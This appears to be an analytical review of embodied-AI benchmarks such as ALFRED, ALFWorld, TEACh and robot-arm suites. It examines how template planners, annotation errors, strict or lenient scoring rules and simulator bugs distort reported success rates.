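Repetitive wording does not explain why household plans can be predicted from the instruction alone. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, measured how often instructions repeat in datasets for household agents and robots. ALFRED has 126,005 distinct sentences, 79.9% of its total, and a vocabulary of 2,627 words. LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark, has 112 distinct sentences, 1.72% of its total, and a vocabulary of 79 words. RT-1, a large collection of real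 robot recordings in kitchens, has 577 distinct sentences among more than 3.7 million, and a vocabulary of 49 words. Part of the contrast arises because robot datasets pair the same command with many recorded attempts.

Wanna and colleagues also compressed the text of each dataset, since repetitive text shrinks more. ALFRED's instructions shrank by a factor of 5.9 and LIBERO's by a factor of 135. For comparison, a collection of instructions that people wrote for chatbots shrank by a factor of 2.75.

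By these measures, ALFRED is one of the most varied embodied datasets, but its 126,005 sentences describe only seven kinds of task. Tasks of the same kind use the same few actions in much the same order, which a check for repeated wording would miss.

Wanna and colleagues found that negations and conditionals each appear in fewer than 2% of instructions in these datasets. The correct plan for an instruction such as "if the mug is dirty, wash it" depends on what the agent sees when it looks at the mug. Without such instructions, an agent can usually choose its steps before seeing the room.

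### Seven hand-written plans

Builders of ALFRED agents soon took advantage of this. In *FILM*, Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021) built an agent from separate modules. One interprets the directive, another maps the room from camera images, and a third suggests where to look for objects not yet on the map. Fixed rules then move the agent and handle the objects.

The language module uses a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a language model suited to classification, to assign the instruction to one of the seven task types. Other copies identify the object, whether the agent has to slice it, its destination, and any movable container involved, such as a cup that holds a knife. The agent then looks up the template for that task type and inserts the names.

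Take the directive "Drop a clean pan on the table". The task type is "clean and place", the object is a pan, the destination is a table, and there is no slicing. The template gives six steps:

1. pick up the pan;
2. put it in the sink basin;
3. turn the faucet on;
4. turn the faucet off;
5. pick up the pan;
6. put it on the table.

Only the pan and the table come from the instruction. If the instruction had been for a clean slice of tomato, the module would have added three steps at the start to pick up a knife, slice the tomato and leave the knife in the sink. The agent still needs its camera to find the pan, the sink and the table, but what it sees can't change the list of steps.

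Min and colleagues wrote all seven templates in less than 20 minutes after looking at seven training episodes, and report that these cover the whole training set of more than 20,000. Their agent, FILM, succeeded in 24.46% of unseen test episodes using only the goal sentence, compared with 16.29% for the previous best agent with the same input. Adding the step-by-step instructions raised FILM's score by only about two points, to 26.49%.

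To see how much the templates contributed, Min and colleagues replaced them with BART, a language model they trained to turn the goal sentence directly into a list of steps. Success fell from 20.10% to 18.03% in new validation rooms and from 24.63% to 20.37% in familiar ones. They concluded that the templates help only marginally, which is true of writing them by hand. But BART also produces the whole list from the sentence before the agent has looked around, so the experiment compares a hand-written pattern with a learned version of it. The small drop fits Jansen's finding that the pattern is easy to learn, but it does not measure what would happen if the right steps differed from room to room.

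*Prompter* (Inoue and Ohashi, 2022) reused FILM's language module unchanged, including its templates. Its agent succeeded in 41.53% of unseen test episodes when given only the goal sentence, 17 percentage points more than FILM, and in 45.32% when also given the step-by-step instructions.

Most of the gain that Inoue and Ohashi could trace came from keeping the agent clear of furniture. An agent can plan its path as if it were a single point if it first enlarges every obstacle on its map by its own radius. In ALFRED that radius is 20 centimetres, but FILM allowed for only 10. When Inoue and Ohashi used FILM's figure in Prompter, its success rate in new validation rooms fell from 50.18% to 28.87%. Removing either of two other physical corrections, one for the agent's reach and one for where it stands when opening things, lowered the rate by about two percentage points.

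Prompter is named for a different feature, which queries a language model about where objects are likely to be. This feature contributed little. The agent scored 48.21% when it searched at random, and it scored slightly higher with FILM's trained search module (50.67%) than with the language model. So success rose a great deal between FILM and Prompter, although both turn instructions into steps in the same way.

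In the same experiments, Inoue and Ohashi gave Prompter the correct interpretation of each directive and replaced its estimates of distances and object outlines with the true values. Using its seven templates, Prompter then succeeded in 80.02% of episodes in new validation rooms, so fixed lists of steps are evidently enough for at least four fifths of that validation set. People succeeded in 91% of a sample of unseen test episodes, but the episodes differ, so the gap is only approximate.

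### Six task types in ALFWorld

ALFWorld, the text-game counterpart of ALFRED, narrows the range of plans further. Shridhar and colleagues divided the episodes of its six task types as follows.

| Task type | Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
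| Cool and place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| Total | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

By default, a program writes the goal sentences from templates. With text commands such as "heat", most plans consist of finding the object, perhaps heating or otherwise treating it, and taking it to its destination. The search remains difficult because the opening text lists the furniture and appliances in the room but not their contents, so the agent may have to open several drawers before it finds a knife.

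In 2020, BUTLER, which Shridhar and colleagues trained on all six task types in the text version, completed only 40% of text episodes in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. By 2026 the text version was nearly solved. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 97.4% with a seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained the model to name its current sub-goal before each action, using reinforcement learning, in which it practises the tasks and receives rewards for success. At that score, it would fail about four episodes in a test set the size of either of ALFWorld's.

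HiPER is more flexible than FILM because it chooses its sub-goals as it goes and can revise them after each observation. But ALFWorld's test episodes come from the same six task types as its training episodes, so HiPER's score of 97.4% doesn't show whether it could plan a new type of task. The same doubt applies to agents that learn from their prompt instead of training, since some ALFWorld prompts include a solved example of the same task type.

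### New wording and new kinds of task

Changing an instruction's wording tests a different ability from changing the task. ALFWorld includes a test of wording that replaces templated goal sentences with ones written by people. When Shridhar and colleagues ran it on BUTLER in the visual simulator, the success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. In new rooms, success at heating tasks fell from 16% to 5%, while success at cleaning tasks stayed at 22%. These task figures are rough because each type had only 17 to 31 episodes in new rooms, but the overall drop shows that much of BUTLER's success depended on familiar phrasing.

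ALFRED includes paraphrased instructions because several people described each demonstration. Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions*, used them to check whether an agent that succeeds with one person's wording also succeeds with another's. They tested individual sub-goals, after telling their agent which one it was working on. When picking up objects in new rooms, MOCA, an agent trained as a single network, succeeded with some wordings and failed with others on 84 of 342 demonstrations. Shinoda and colleagues' agent, which first translates each step of the instructions into an action and an object, did so on 36 of 340. When they gave it the correct action and object, the number fell to 12 of 343.

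This supports the template approach. Once an agent has converted a sentence into a task type and a few names, the original phrasing matters much less. The conversion is fairly accurate for single steps. Shinoda and colleagues' classifier identified the action correctly for 91% to 99% of instructions, depending on the action, and its argument for 65% to 96%.

FILM's classifier would mislabel any new kind of task, because it has only seven possible outputs. It would assign a request to water a plant to one of the seven, and the agent would do the wrong chore. The standard splits of both benchmarks would not expose this error, because they change the rooms but not the task types. A direct test would leave one task type out of training, or combine familiar operations in an order that no template contains, such as washing an apple and then chilling it.

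### Sensible engineering and weak evidence

Min and colleagues defend templates as cheaper than the alternatives. Other ALFRED agents learned from expert demonstrations or from lists of sub-tasks attached to each episode, both of which would be expensive to collect in real homes. The templates replaced both and took twenty minutes to write. Min and colleagues recommend templates even for more complex tasks, though they also call for better ways to turn instructions into steps without relying on fixed task types. Templates seem right for a robot with a known set of chores. Washing a pan involves a sink in almost every home, so an engineer has no reason to make the robot discover that.

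Inoue and Ohashi, who used the same templates with more success, advise future researchers to avoid them. An agent following a fixed list cannot add a step, such as opening a closed cupboard to reach the pan. The templates also keep only the names of objects, so "the red mug by the sink" becomes "mug", and if there are several mugs the agent takes any of them. Most ALFRED tasks accept any object of the right type, which Inoue and Ohashi describe as "leaving this misbehaviour unpunished". They reported the lower of Prompter's two scores on the public leaderboard because the other run relied on knowledge they considered too specific to ALFRED.

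The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different needs. A template agent's success rate is a roughly accurate guide for someone building a robot for seven chores. It is weak evidence that an agent can follow instructions its designers did not anticipate, since FILM and Prompter led the benchmark without that ability. Their scores are much better evidence about vision and movement, and poor vision lowers them. FILM's success rate in new validation rooms rose from 20.10% to 55.05% when it was given correct distances and object outlines.

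The same limit applies to agents that learn their plans. A network that has learned only seven sequences and how to fill them in could succeed on the same ALFRED episodes as a network that can break any request into steps.

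## Errors in the instructions and the reference plans

An agent can fail an episode by misreading a correct instruction or by following a wrong one, and both count equally against the success rate. Jansen examined why a language model's plans for ALFRED tasks differed from the gold plans and traced many of the differences to ALFRED itself. Some directives named the wrong object or left out part of the task, so the model had little chance of predicting the gold plan.

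### One hundred failed plans

Jansen randomly sampled 100 development-set failures from the condition in which the model had the starting location. In that condition, the model matched 58.2% of test plans.

| What went wrong | Share of failed plans |
|---|---|
| Wrong location | 45% |
| Steps out of position after an extra or missing step | 22% |
| Extra step that was incorrect | 22% |
| Directive contradicts the gold plan | 17% |
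| Directive leaves out part of the task | 13% |
| Missing step | 12% |
| Extra step that did no harm | 7% |
| Steps in a different order | 5% |
| Wrong object | 4% |

The shares add up to 147% because a plan can fail in several ways at once. For example, the gold plan for the directive "turn on a light" first fetches an object to examine in the light. A model that goes straight to the lamp misses the fetching steps, which also puts its remaining steps in the wrong positions. This one omission could place a plan in three rows of the table.

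In one contradiction, the directive mentions a watering can but the gold plan uses a tea pot. The distinction between contradictions and omissions is unclear. For example, one directive asks for a heated mug to go in the microwave, but the gold plan heats the mug there and then puts it in a cabinet. Jansen counts this as an omission, though it could equally be a contradiction.

Wrong locations are the largest group of failures. In 15% of the failures, the model and the gold plan put used cutlery in different places. In one, the gold plan leaves the knife on the countertop after slicing lettuce, while the model puts it in the microwave. Better vision would not fix all the location errors, because a camera can show where the lettuce is but not which arbitrary spot the planner selected for the knife.

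Jansen concludes that faults in the data may explain nearly a third of the failures. If the contradictions and omissions never overlap, they account for 30%. The model failed on 41.8% of plans, so crediting it with all of these would raise its accuracy to

58.2 + 0.30 × 41.8 ≈ 70.7%

This is an upper bound on the gain from repairing those directives. If every plan with an omission also had a contradiction, only 17% of failures would involve a data fault, and the result would be about 65.3%. It would be lower still if some of the plans also had a mistake that a better directive would not prevent, such as a wrong location. The calculation is also rough because it applies shares from the development set to a test score, and those shares come from only 100 failures.

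Jansen examined only failures, so the analysis doesn't show how many of the matching plans also had faulty directives. A model can match a faulty record if it has learned the same mistake from the training data, and repairing the record would lower its score.

### How a wrong directive passes ALFRED's check

Shridhar and colleagues checked ALFRED's demonstrations and language separately. They replayed each demonstration in the simulator to confirm that a perfect model could reproduce it. The workers who validated the language compared the directives only with one another, so if all three writers mistake a tea pot for a watering can, the directives agree and the mistake stays in the dataset.

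Omissions can also get through because the step-by-step instructions may supply what the goal sentence lacks. In one example from the dataset, the robot has to wash a cloth and put it on a rack. One worker's goal sentence is just "Clean a red cloth", but the worker's last step is to place it on the rack. Someone comparing full directives could reasonably conclude that all three described the same actions. Jansen's model received only the goal sentence, so it had no information about the rack.

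In the same example, the other two workers called the cloth a rag and a pink towel, and a validator had to accept such variation. These legitimate differences in wording make a real error easy to overlook, and validators had little time to read carefully. Shridhar and colleagues paid 35 cents for comparing five sets of three directives, or seven cents a set. At ten dollars an hour, that would be about 25 seconds per set.

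### What the 91% human success rate measures

People succeeded on 91% of 100 randomly chosen directives from ALFRED's unseen test split, which Shridhar and colleagues took as a sign that the directives match the demonstrations well. Jansen found data faults in up to 30% of a sample that contained only failed plans. Since 41.8% of all plans failed, this amounts to up to about 12.5% of all plans, not far from the 9% of directives on which people failed.

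The two figures still measure different things. Jansen's analysis measures whether a goal sentence gives enough correct information to predict the stored steps, while the human test measures whether a person who can see the room can reach the required end state. Someone who reads "watering can" in a room with only a tea pot will probably take the tea pot and pass, so the human success rate can be high even when many directives contain mistakes. Human error may also account for some of the 9%.

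For the same reasons, 91% is a reference point and not a ceiling for agents. An agent can outscore people by making fewer slips, or by learning what ALFRED's writers usually mean by a misleading phrase.

### Repairs in EmbodiedBench

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found further errors when they adapted ALFRED for *EmbodiedBench*, which tests multimodal language models. Some directives had "potato" where the task involved a tomato, so an agent that followed them could not complete the episode. ALFRED's validators had rejected other directives for this kind of error but evidently missed some.

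Yang and colleagues also found problems in the simulator code they had taken from Lota-Bench, an earlier benchmark for language-model planners. Its "put down" action could leave an object on top of the sink instead of in it, so a correct plan failed. The code also could not distinguish objects of the same type, which ruled out ALFRED's task of placing two of them. They fixed the first problem by hand and the second by numbering the objects, as in "cabinet_2".

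For the instructions, they selected 50 episodes with fewer than 15 steps from ALFRED's seen validation split and rewrote the directives to make them less ambiguous and easier to solve. They then used GPT-4o to adapt these into most of the episodes in two further sets of 50, one requiring common sense and the other with longer, more complicated wording. Two more sets, on visual appearance and spatial relations, came directly from the original dataset. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 72% of the 50 basic episodes, 60% of the appearance episodes and 58% of the spatial ones. The appearance and spatial sets are probably harder by design, but leftover errors in the original directives may also have lowered their scores.

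Yang and colleagues do not report scores on the same episodes before and after the repairs, so the 72% does not show how much the errors had lowered scores. Comparing it with ordinary ALFRED scores would not help, because their version also lets agents use commands such as "find an apple" instead of moving step by step.

### When an error lowers a score and when it raises one

The effect of faulty episodes depends on how an agent does on them. Let *e* be the share of episodes that are flawed, *s* the agent's success rate on the sound ones, and *q* the share of flawed episodes for which it gets credit. Then

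observed score = (1 − *e*)*s* + *eq*

If a fraction *e* of the episodes are flawed, and the agent scores *q* on those and *s* on the sound ones, its overall score is *s* + *e*(*q* − *s*). The flawed episodes therefore lower the score if *q* is smaller than *s* and raise it if *q* is larger.

Random errors usually lower scores. If one writer types "left" instead of "right" in a single directive, an agent has no pattern to learn, and *q* is likely to be low for every agent. If *q* is zero, even a perfect agent cannot score above 1 − *e*. When *q* is the same for all agents, their order doesn't change, but the gaps between their scores are multiplied by 1 − *e*.

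Errors that recur in both the training and the test data can instead raise the score of an agent that learns them. If writers regularly call the tea pot a watering can, an agent trained on their directives can learn to fetch the tea pot when asked for a watering can. It then gets credit on the flawed episodes, while an agent that correctly identifies watering cans may fail them.

Flawed episodes can reverse the ranking of two agents. In an invented example, a tenth of the episodes are flawed (*e* = 0.1). Agent A succeeds on 80% of the sound episodes and gets credit for 10% of the flawed ones. Agent B succeeds on only 76% of the sound episodes, but it has learned the annotators' habits and gets credit for 60% of the flawed ones. Agent B therefore scores 74.4% overall and Agent A scores 73%, although Agent A does better on the sound episodes.

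- Agent A: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73.0%
- Agent B: 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 74.4%

B scores higher although A is better at the task. With these values of *s* and *q*, the order reverses when more than about 7.4% of the episodes are flawed.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) documents errors in BIRD, a test outside robotics where models turn questions into database queries. It traces several of them to annotators who forgot a keyword that stops a query from counting duplicates. One model, CHESS, included the keyword and was marked wrong. Another, SFT CodeS-15B, left it out on two questions, as the annotators had, and lost credit on both when the reference queries were corrected. After all the corrections, models moved five places in the ranking on average and up to nine.

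An agent that pays little attention to the instruction can also get credit on flawed episodes. Suppose the instruction says "potato", the check requires a tomato, and agents usually handle tomatoes in that kitchen. An agent that defaults to the usual object may pass, while one that follows the instruction will fail. Wrong instructions can therefore penalize the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

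Faulty training labels can go unnoticed for a similar reason. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a tool for finding demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction. To test it, its designers mislabelled 30% of otherwise clean simulated data. They evaluated the resulting policies on standard episodes and on altered ones with the same scene but a different request, such as milk instead of alphabet soup. A policy that always picks up the soup in that scene would pass the standard episode however bad its training labels were, but fail the altered one.

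Labels written by a program can have many such faults. *ProcVLM*, a method for judging a robot's progress through a task, relies on automatically generated descriptions of each stage in recorded robot runs. *ProcVLM* (2026) reports that only 49.44% of 92,465 runs passed a manual audit. The pass rate was 33.44% for DROID, one of the source datasets, where missing or vague task instructions were a common cause of failure. One wrong description, or one stage boundary more than a second off, was enough to reject a whole run, so much of the rejected data may still be useful, and the failure rate is not comparable with the shares in Jansen's analysis.

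### Repairs to robot-arm suites

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, audited seven robot-arm benchmarks after noticing that some faster versions of a policy, which skip part of its computation, scored higher than the original. They found 22 bugs, many of them mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the success check, and measured how repairs affect scores.

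In RoboTwin's *Handover Block* task, the instruction is "Grab the red block with the left arm." The success check also requires the right arm to take the block and put it on a pad, so a policy that only follows the instruction fails. In VLABench's *Select Painting* task, the instruction is to pick up a painting, but the demonstrated solution is to press a button. In one task from LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO designed to expose memorization, the stove has to end up off, but the instruction is to turn it on because the software takes the instruction from an old file name.

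The table shows success rates, in percent, before and after repair for the full policy and three faster versions of it.

| Task | Full policy | DP-Cache-Fast | DP-Cache-Slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Shoe | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 | 66 → 67 | 68 → 69 |
| Handover Block | 18 → 29 | 15 → 26 | 20 → 27 | 16 → 25 |
| Select Painting | 9 → 22 | 8 → 21 | 8 → 19 | 6 → 14 |
| LIBERO-PRO Object-Task | 0.0 → 10.6 | 0.0 → 10.6 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 10.6 |
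| LIBERO-PRO Spatial-Task | 0.4 → 53.2 | 0.4 → 52.8 | 0.6 → 52.2 | 0.6 → 52.2 |

Every score in the table rose, so these bugs had been causing some successes to be counted as failures. *Place Shoe* also shows how a shared convention can favour one policy over another. The instruction only says to put the shoe on the mat, but the scripted demonstrations always point the toe to the left, and the check required this too. The full policy sometimes placed the shoe facing right and failed. When the check began to accept both directions, the full policy gained nine points and went from last to first. The faster versions gained only a point each, evidently because they had kept to the demonstrated direction more often.

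The full policy also moved from last to first on Spatial-Task, but the four versions are within about a point of each other both before and after the repair, so their order means little. The jump from 0.4% to 53.2% matters much more. If the policy got no credit on flawed episodes, the formula implies that about 99% of the episodes were flawed. Most of the failure on this memorization test came from the benchmark rather than from an inability to follow changed instructions. On Object-Task, the policy still fails nearly 90% of the time after the repair, so the original conclusion that it cannot follow a changed instruction may hold there.

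Some contradictions between instructions and demonstrations don't affect the score. In RoboTwin's *Place Bread Basket*, some instructions specify both arms, but the demonstrations use one. The success check tests only the bread's final position, so a policy that copies the demonstration passes even though it disobeys the instruction.

Chen and colleagues counted bugs rather than flawed episodes. One bug can affect a whole task or only a few of its instructions, so the total of 22 does not give an error rate for any of the suites.

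### Missing labels and vague routes in navigation

In object navigation, the instruction names only a category, such as "television", and the agent has to find one and stop near it. The reference data lists the known objects and the viewpoints from which a stop counts as a success. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen multimodal models on 100 episodes from each of three such benchmarks. In one episode, an agent stopped in front of an unlabelled television, and the benchmark recorded a failure because the nearest labelled one was 11.3 metres away. In another, the agent stood beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but on a side with no accepted viewpoints.

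Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 63 of the 300 episodes, and the target was visible in 39 of those failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second score that also gives credit if the target appears in one of the last three images before the agent stops. They report these results, in percent, for MP3D, the benchmark with the largest changes.

| | Original labels | With credit for visible targets |
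|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 74 |
| Human volunteer | 71 | 85 |

The two leading models swap places, but the new leader is ahead by one episode. GPT-5.5 gains the most, and the gap between it and Claude Opus 5.5 narrows from 23 points to 14.

The second score is probably too generous. An agent can see a television across a room without having reached it, and Claude Opus 5.5 itself judged whether the targets were visible, with no independent human check. But the original labels are clearly too strict. The volunteer on MP3D reported succeeding in more than 95% of episodes, compared with 71% by the benchmark's labels. The lower score reflects the labels more than the difficulty of finding the targets.

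Reference answers can be doubtful too. On HM-EQA, a question-answering benchmark in the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave 19 answers that the benchmark rejected. A model-assisted review found that in seven of these cases the answer was defensible or the question was ambiguous, and one more question had corrupted answer options. Zhou and colleagues say that the seven cases need further review and do not prove the reference answers wrong.

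Route instructions can be free of factual errors and still fit several routes. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate instructions from the continuous version of Room-to-Room for ambiguity about which way to go, with lower scores meaning greater ambiguity. The average was 51.7 for episodes that agents failed and 77.3 for those they completed. Ratings for ambiguity about where to stop were also 17.7 points lower for failed episodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity directly makes failure more likely, but a correlation cannot establish that. Long routes through repetitive buildings are harder both to describe clearly and to follow, so part of the difference may come from the routes.

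## What the scoring rule accepts as correct

Even with a correct directive and gold plan, a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as success, and whether the same behaviour passes can depend on the rule. One kind of rule compares the agent's steps with the gold plan. Another checks only the final state of the room, and a third gives partial credit for each goal condition met in that state.

### One extra step

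For the directive "Put a mug with a spoon in the sink", the gold plan goes straight from picking up the mug to putting it in the sink basin. Jansen's GPT-2 planner added a command between these two that sends the agent to the sink basin. The addition is harmless because the agent has to be at the sink anyway. But Jansen's rule compares the plans position by position, and the extra command pushes "put the mug in the sink basin" down one place, so that command no longer matches. In a longer plan, the same would happen to every later command.

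The table compares three ways of handling this directive, assuming the final check has three conditions: a spoon is in a mug, a mug is in the sink, and the mug in the sink is the one with the spoon.

| Behaviour | Gold-plan match | Final state | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gold plan | Pass | Pass | 3/3 |
| Adds the command to go to the sink | Fail | Pass | 3/3 |
| Leaves the spoon on the counter | Fail | Fail | 1/3 |

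Plan matching gives the last two the same score, although only one of them leaves the chore undone.

Scores also depend on how strictly the rule matches object names. Without seeing the room, a planner cannot know that the simulator calls the only lamp there a "desk lamp". Jansen's permissive rule accepts "lamp" because it requires only one word in common, but the strict rule does not. Switching to the strict rule lowers GPT-2's score for whole plans from 26.1% to 22.2% and the RNN's from 23.6% to 17.1%, which doubles GPT-2's lead. The permissive rule can also accept real mistakes, such as "knife" for "butter knife", which are different objects in ALFRED.

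Plan matching can reward behavior that has nothing to do with the task. For example, GPT-2 learned to leave used cutlery in the fridge or the microwave. It gains credit when its choice matches the planner's and loses credit when it doesn't, however sensible the alternative. Most of these disagreements wouldn't affect a final-state check, because a task like putting a hot potato slice on the counter has no condition about the knife.

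Jansen expects that an agent following a plan with harmless extra steps or reordered steps would usually have succeeded. Together with the cutlery disagreements, such steps appeared in at most 27% of the failed plans. If those plans had no other faults, accepting all of them would raise GPT-2's score, given the starting location, from 58.2% to

58.2 + 0.27 × 41.8 ≈ 69.5%

The true gain is probably smaller, because many failed plans had more than one fault.

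### Any slice on any counter

When the task is to put a hot potato slice on a counter top, ALFRED accepts any hot slice on any counter top. But an agent could slice every potato in the kitchen, leave the knife in the microwave and still pass. Shridhar and colleagues found that their baseline sometimes heated the same egg several times, which does not lower its success rate.

The path-weighted scores do penalize wasted steps. They multiply a score *s* by the length of the expert demonstration, *L*\*, divided by the length of the agent's run, *L*, if the agent's run is longer:

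weighted score = *s* × *L*\* / max(*L*\*, *L*)

If the expert took 50 actions and the agent succeeds in 80, the agent scores 50/80, or 62.5%. If the agent takes 80 actions and meets only half of the conditions, its weighted goal-condition score is 31.25%. An agent that finishes in 40 actions, fewer than the expert, earns no bonus.

This formula uses the length of the expert's route as the standard, but ALFRED's expert knew where everything was. An agent that has to open three drawers to find the knife loses credit for searching, even if it searches well. The penalty is modest for a competent searcher. People's success rate fell from 91.0% to 85.8% after weighting, whereas the best baseline's rate in familiar rooms fell from 4.0% to 2.0%. The expert's route is also not always the shortest, so an agent can sometimes waste a few steps without losing credit.

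TEACh uses the same formula with a human's run as the standard, so if the person took detours, the agent can take some too before its score drops. Its published figures also show how much the averaging method matters. On one test in familiar rooms, Padmakumar and colleagues report a goal-condition success of 1.42% before weighting and 4.82% after. The formula can only lower an episode's score, so a plain average over episodes could not have produced that increase. The weighted average presumably gave some episodes more influence than others.

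### When a person's actions become the answer

TEACh's main test, Execution from Dialogue History (EDH), checks the final state, but it takes the required state from what a person did. Padmakumar and colleagues cut each recorded session into shorter episodes at points where someone sent a message. The agent receives the conversation and actions so far, and succeeds only if it produces every relevant change that the human Follower made before the next message. In one episode, the Follower cleared items out of the sink to make room for a pot, which turned out not to fit. An agent passes only if it moves a potato, the pot and the cleared items to the right places.

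Some of the human Followers were evidently exploring or playing around rather than acting efficiently. Padmakumar and colleagues filtered the episodes so that the check would cover only changes that advanced the task, but *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) still found many unnecessary requirements in the filtered data. In new rooms, 35.6% of EDH episodes required at least one of four kinds of change that the dialogue did not call for, such as leaving a tap running or picking something up without putting it down. In coffee-making episodes, the unneeded change was often to the coffee machine's switch. If the person left the machine on, an agent fails if it makes the coffee and then turns the machine off.

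An agent that did only what the dialogue asked would therefore fail about a third of the episodes. This would account for much of a strong agent's failure rate, but it explains much less of the failure rate of the agents of the time, the best of which succeeded in only about 10% of episodes in new rooms.

EDH also has episodes that are too easy. Some begin just before the last action of a sequence, when the agent is already holding an object and only has to put it down. Padmakumar and colleagues found that even an agent acting at random passed 1.89% of test episodes in new rooms, all of them very short. So EDH can score an accurate agent too low and a weak one too high.

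In TEACh's second test, Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD), the agent receives the whole conversation and must do the complete chore. Padmakumar and colleagues say the test compares the agent's result with the changes made over the whole session. According to Min and colleagues, the check depends only on the chore's requirements, so slicing the tomato correctly is enough, however the person did it. They compared three agents in new rooms: the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), which learns to copy people's individual actions; FILM, the template agent from ALFRED, which they adapted to dialogue; and Symbiote, another modular agent.

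| Agent | EDH success (%) | TfD success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Symbiote | 10.1 | – |
| FILM | 10.2 | 2.9 |

FILM's success rate is 1.3 times E.T.'s on EDH and nearly six times E.T.'s on TfD. The change in scoring rule may explain the larger ratio on TfD, but so may the much longer tasks and the very low success rates.

The agents' behaviour gives more direct evidence against imitation. In new rooms, people put an object down and immediately picked it up again in 28.3% of the demonstrations. E.T. did this in 47.1% of its episodes, sometimes ten or more times in a row, while Symbiote did it in 2.5% and FILM never did. E.T. had copied the action but not whatever reason people had for it, such as getting a better view.

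Min and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should score whether an agent reaches the goal, and that researchers should avoid training agents by imitation. A program can check whether a household chore is done, so the benchmark need not treat a person's mistakes as part of the correct answer. The case against training agents to imitate people is less complete, since it rests largely on one agent that copies low-level actions.

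Min and colleagues also show that scoring goals has its own weakness, because an agent can succeed without using what it was told. They selected episodes in which the person had taken a needed object out of a closed cupboard or container, and checked whether the agents used the Commander's answer about where it was. In familiar rooms, E.T. succeeded in 8.97% of these episodes and FILM in 9.59%, but never by using the answer. If the Commander says that the fork is in a cabinet, an agent can take another fork from the table and pass. That may be fine for someone who just wants a fork, but it isn't evidence that the agent understood the conversation. Min and colleagues therefore say that an ideal evaluation would capture both task success and actions in context.

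### Scenes that a planner or a person can solve

The final check applies only to scenes that remain in the benchmark, and benchmarks remove scenes in different ways. ALFRED keeps only episodes that its planner completed, and TEACh keeps only sessions that people completed, about three quarters of the 4,365 it recorded. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) notes that TEACh therefore keeps many awkward cases, such as when a pot is too big for the sink but a person can use a cup to fill it.

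ALFRED's filter guarantees that each episode has a solution, but it also removes scenes that need this kind of improvisation, which probably makes scores higher than they would be in unfiltered kitchens. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for a pair of agents that had to complete TEACh's chores together, and the pair succeeded 24.4% of the time. Deitke and colleagues report that awkward cases for planning caused most of the failures. The success rate was also lower because the rules were unfinished and gave the agents no working procedure for four of the 12 chores.

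TEACh's filter makes the benchmark easier by removing human sessions that failed because an object was hard to see or place. It also removes sessions that failed because of a lost connection or a partner who stopped responding, but removing those does no harm.

RoboTwin 2.0, the two-armed robot suite, still filters starting arrangements as ALFRED does, by running a scripted demonstration on each one and testing the policy only where the demonstration passes. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 22 arrangements that this filter had removed from a task of placing a can in a basket. In 16 of them, the physics engine had thrown an object across the scene during the demonstration. When they replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart, 13 of the 22 passed, which shows that the filter had removed them because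 of a fault in the simulator and not because the task was impossible.

### False successes and false failures

The same fault affects the policies under test. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put the can in the basket and let go. The engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and separated them in a single step, which launched the can at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Zhou and colleagues found such events in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five container tasks. Not all 40 episodes would otherwise have succeeded. Replaying them with the ejection suppressed raised the success rate on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%. When the researchers corrected the engine's calculation and ran 100 new episodes, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98, compared with 89 before.

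In this case the scoring rule was correct and the simulated world was faulty, but scoring rules can be faulty too. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for such faults in 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (a larger version of RoboCasa) and RoboDojo, a newer suite. A language model read each instruction and the code of its success check, and proposed situations in which the check might not match the instruction. It then created these situations in the simulator and ran the original check. A second model, which saw images but not the code, judged whether the robot had carried out the instruction.

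The search found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed them all. Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and used both the old and new versions to score the same runs of existing policies.

| Suite | Faults that pass bad runs | Faults that fail good runs | Change in policies' success rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | −3.9 to −2.7 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | −3.8 to 0 |
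| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | +0.9 to +9.1 |

The original checks therefore made policies look better on two suites and worse on the third. On RoboDojo, the repair changed the verdict on 9.1% of the most affected policy's runs. The ranges for RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo cover only tasks with a known fault, so the effect on a full benchmark score would be smaller.

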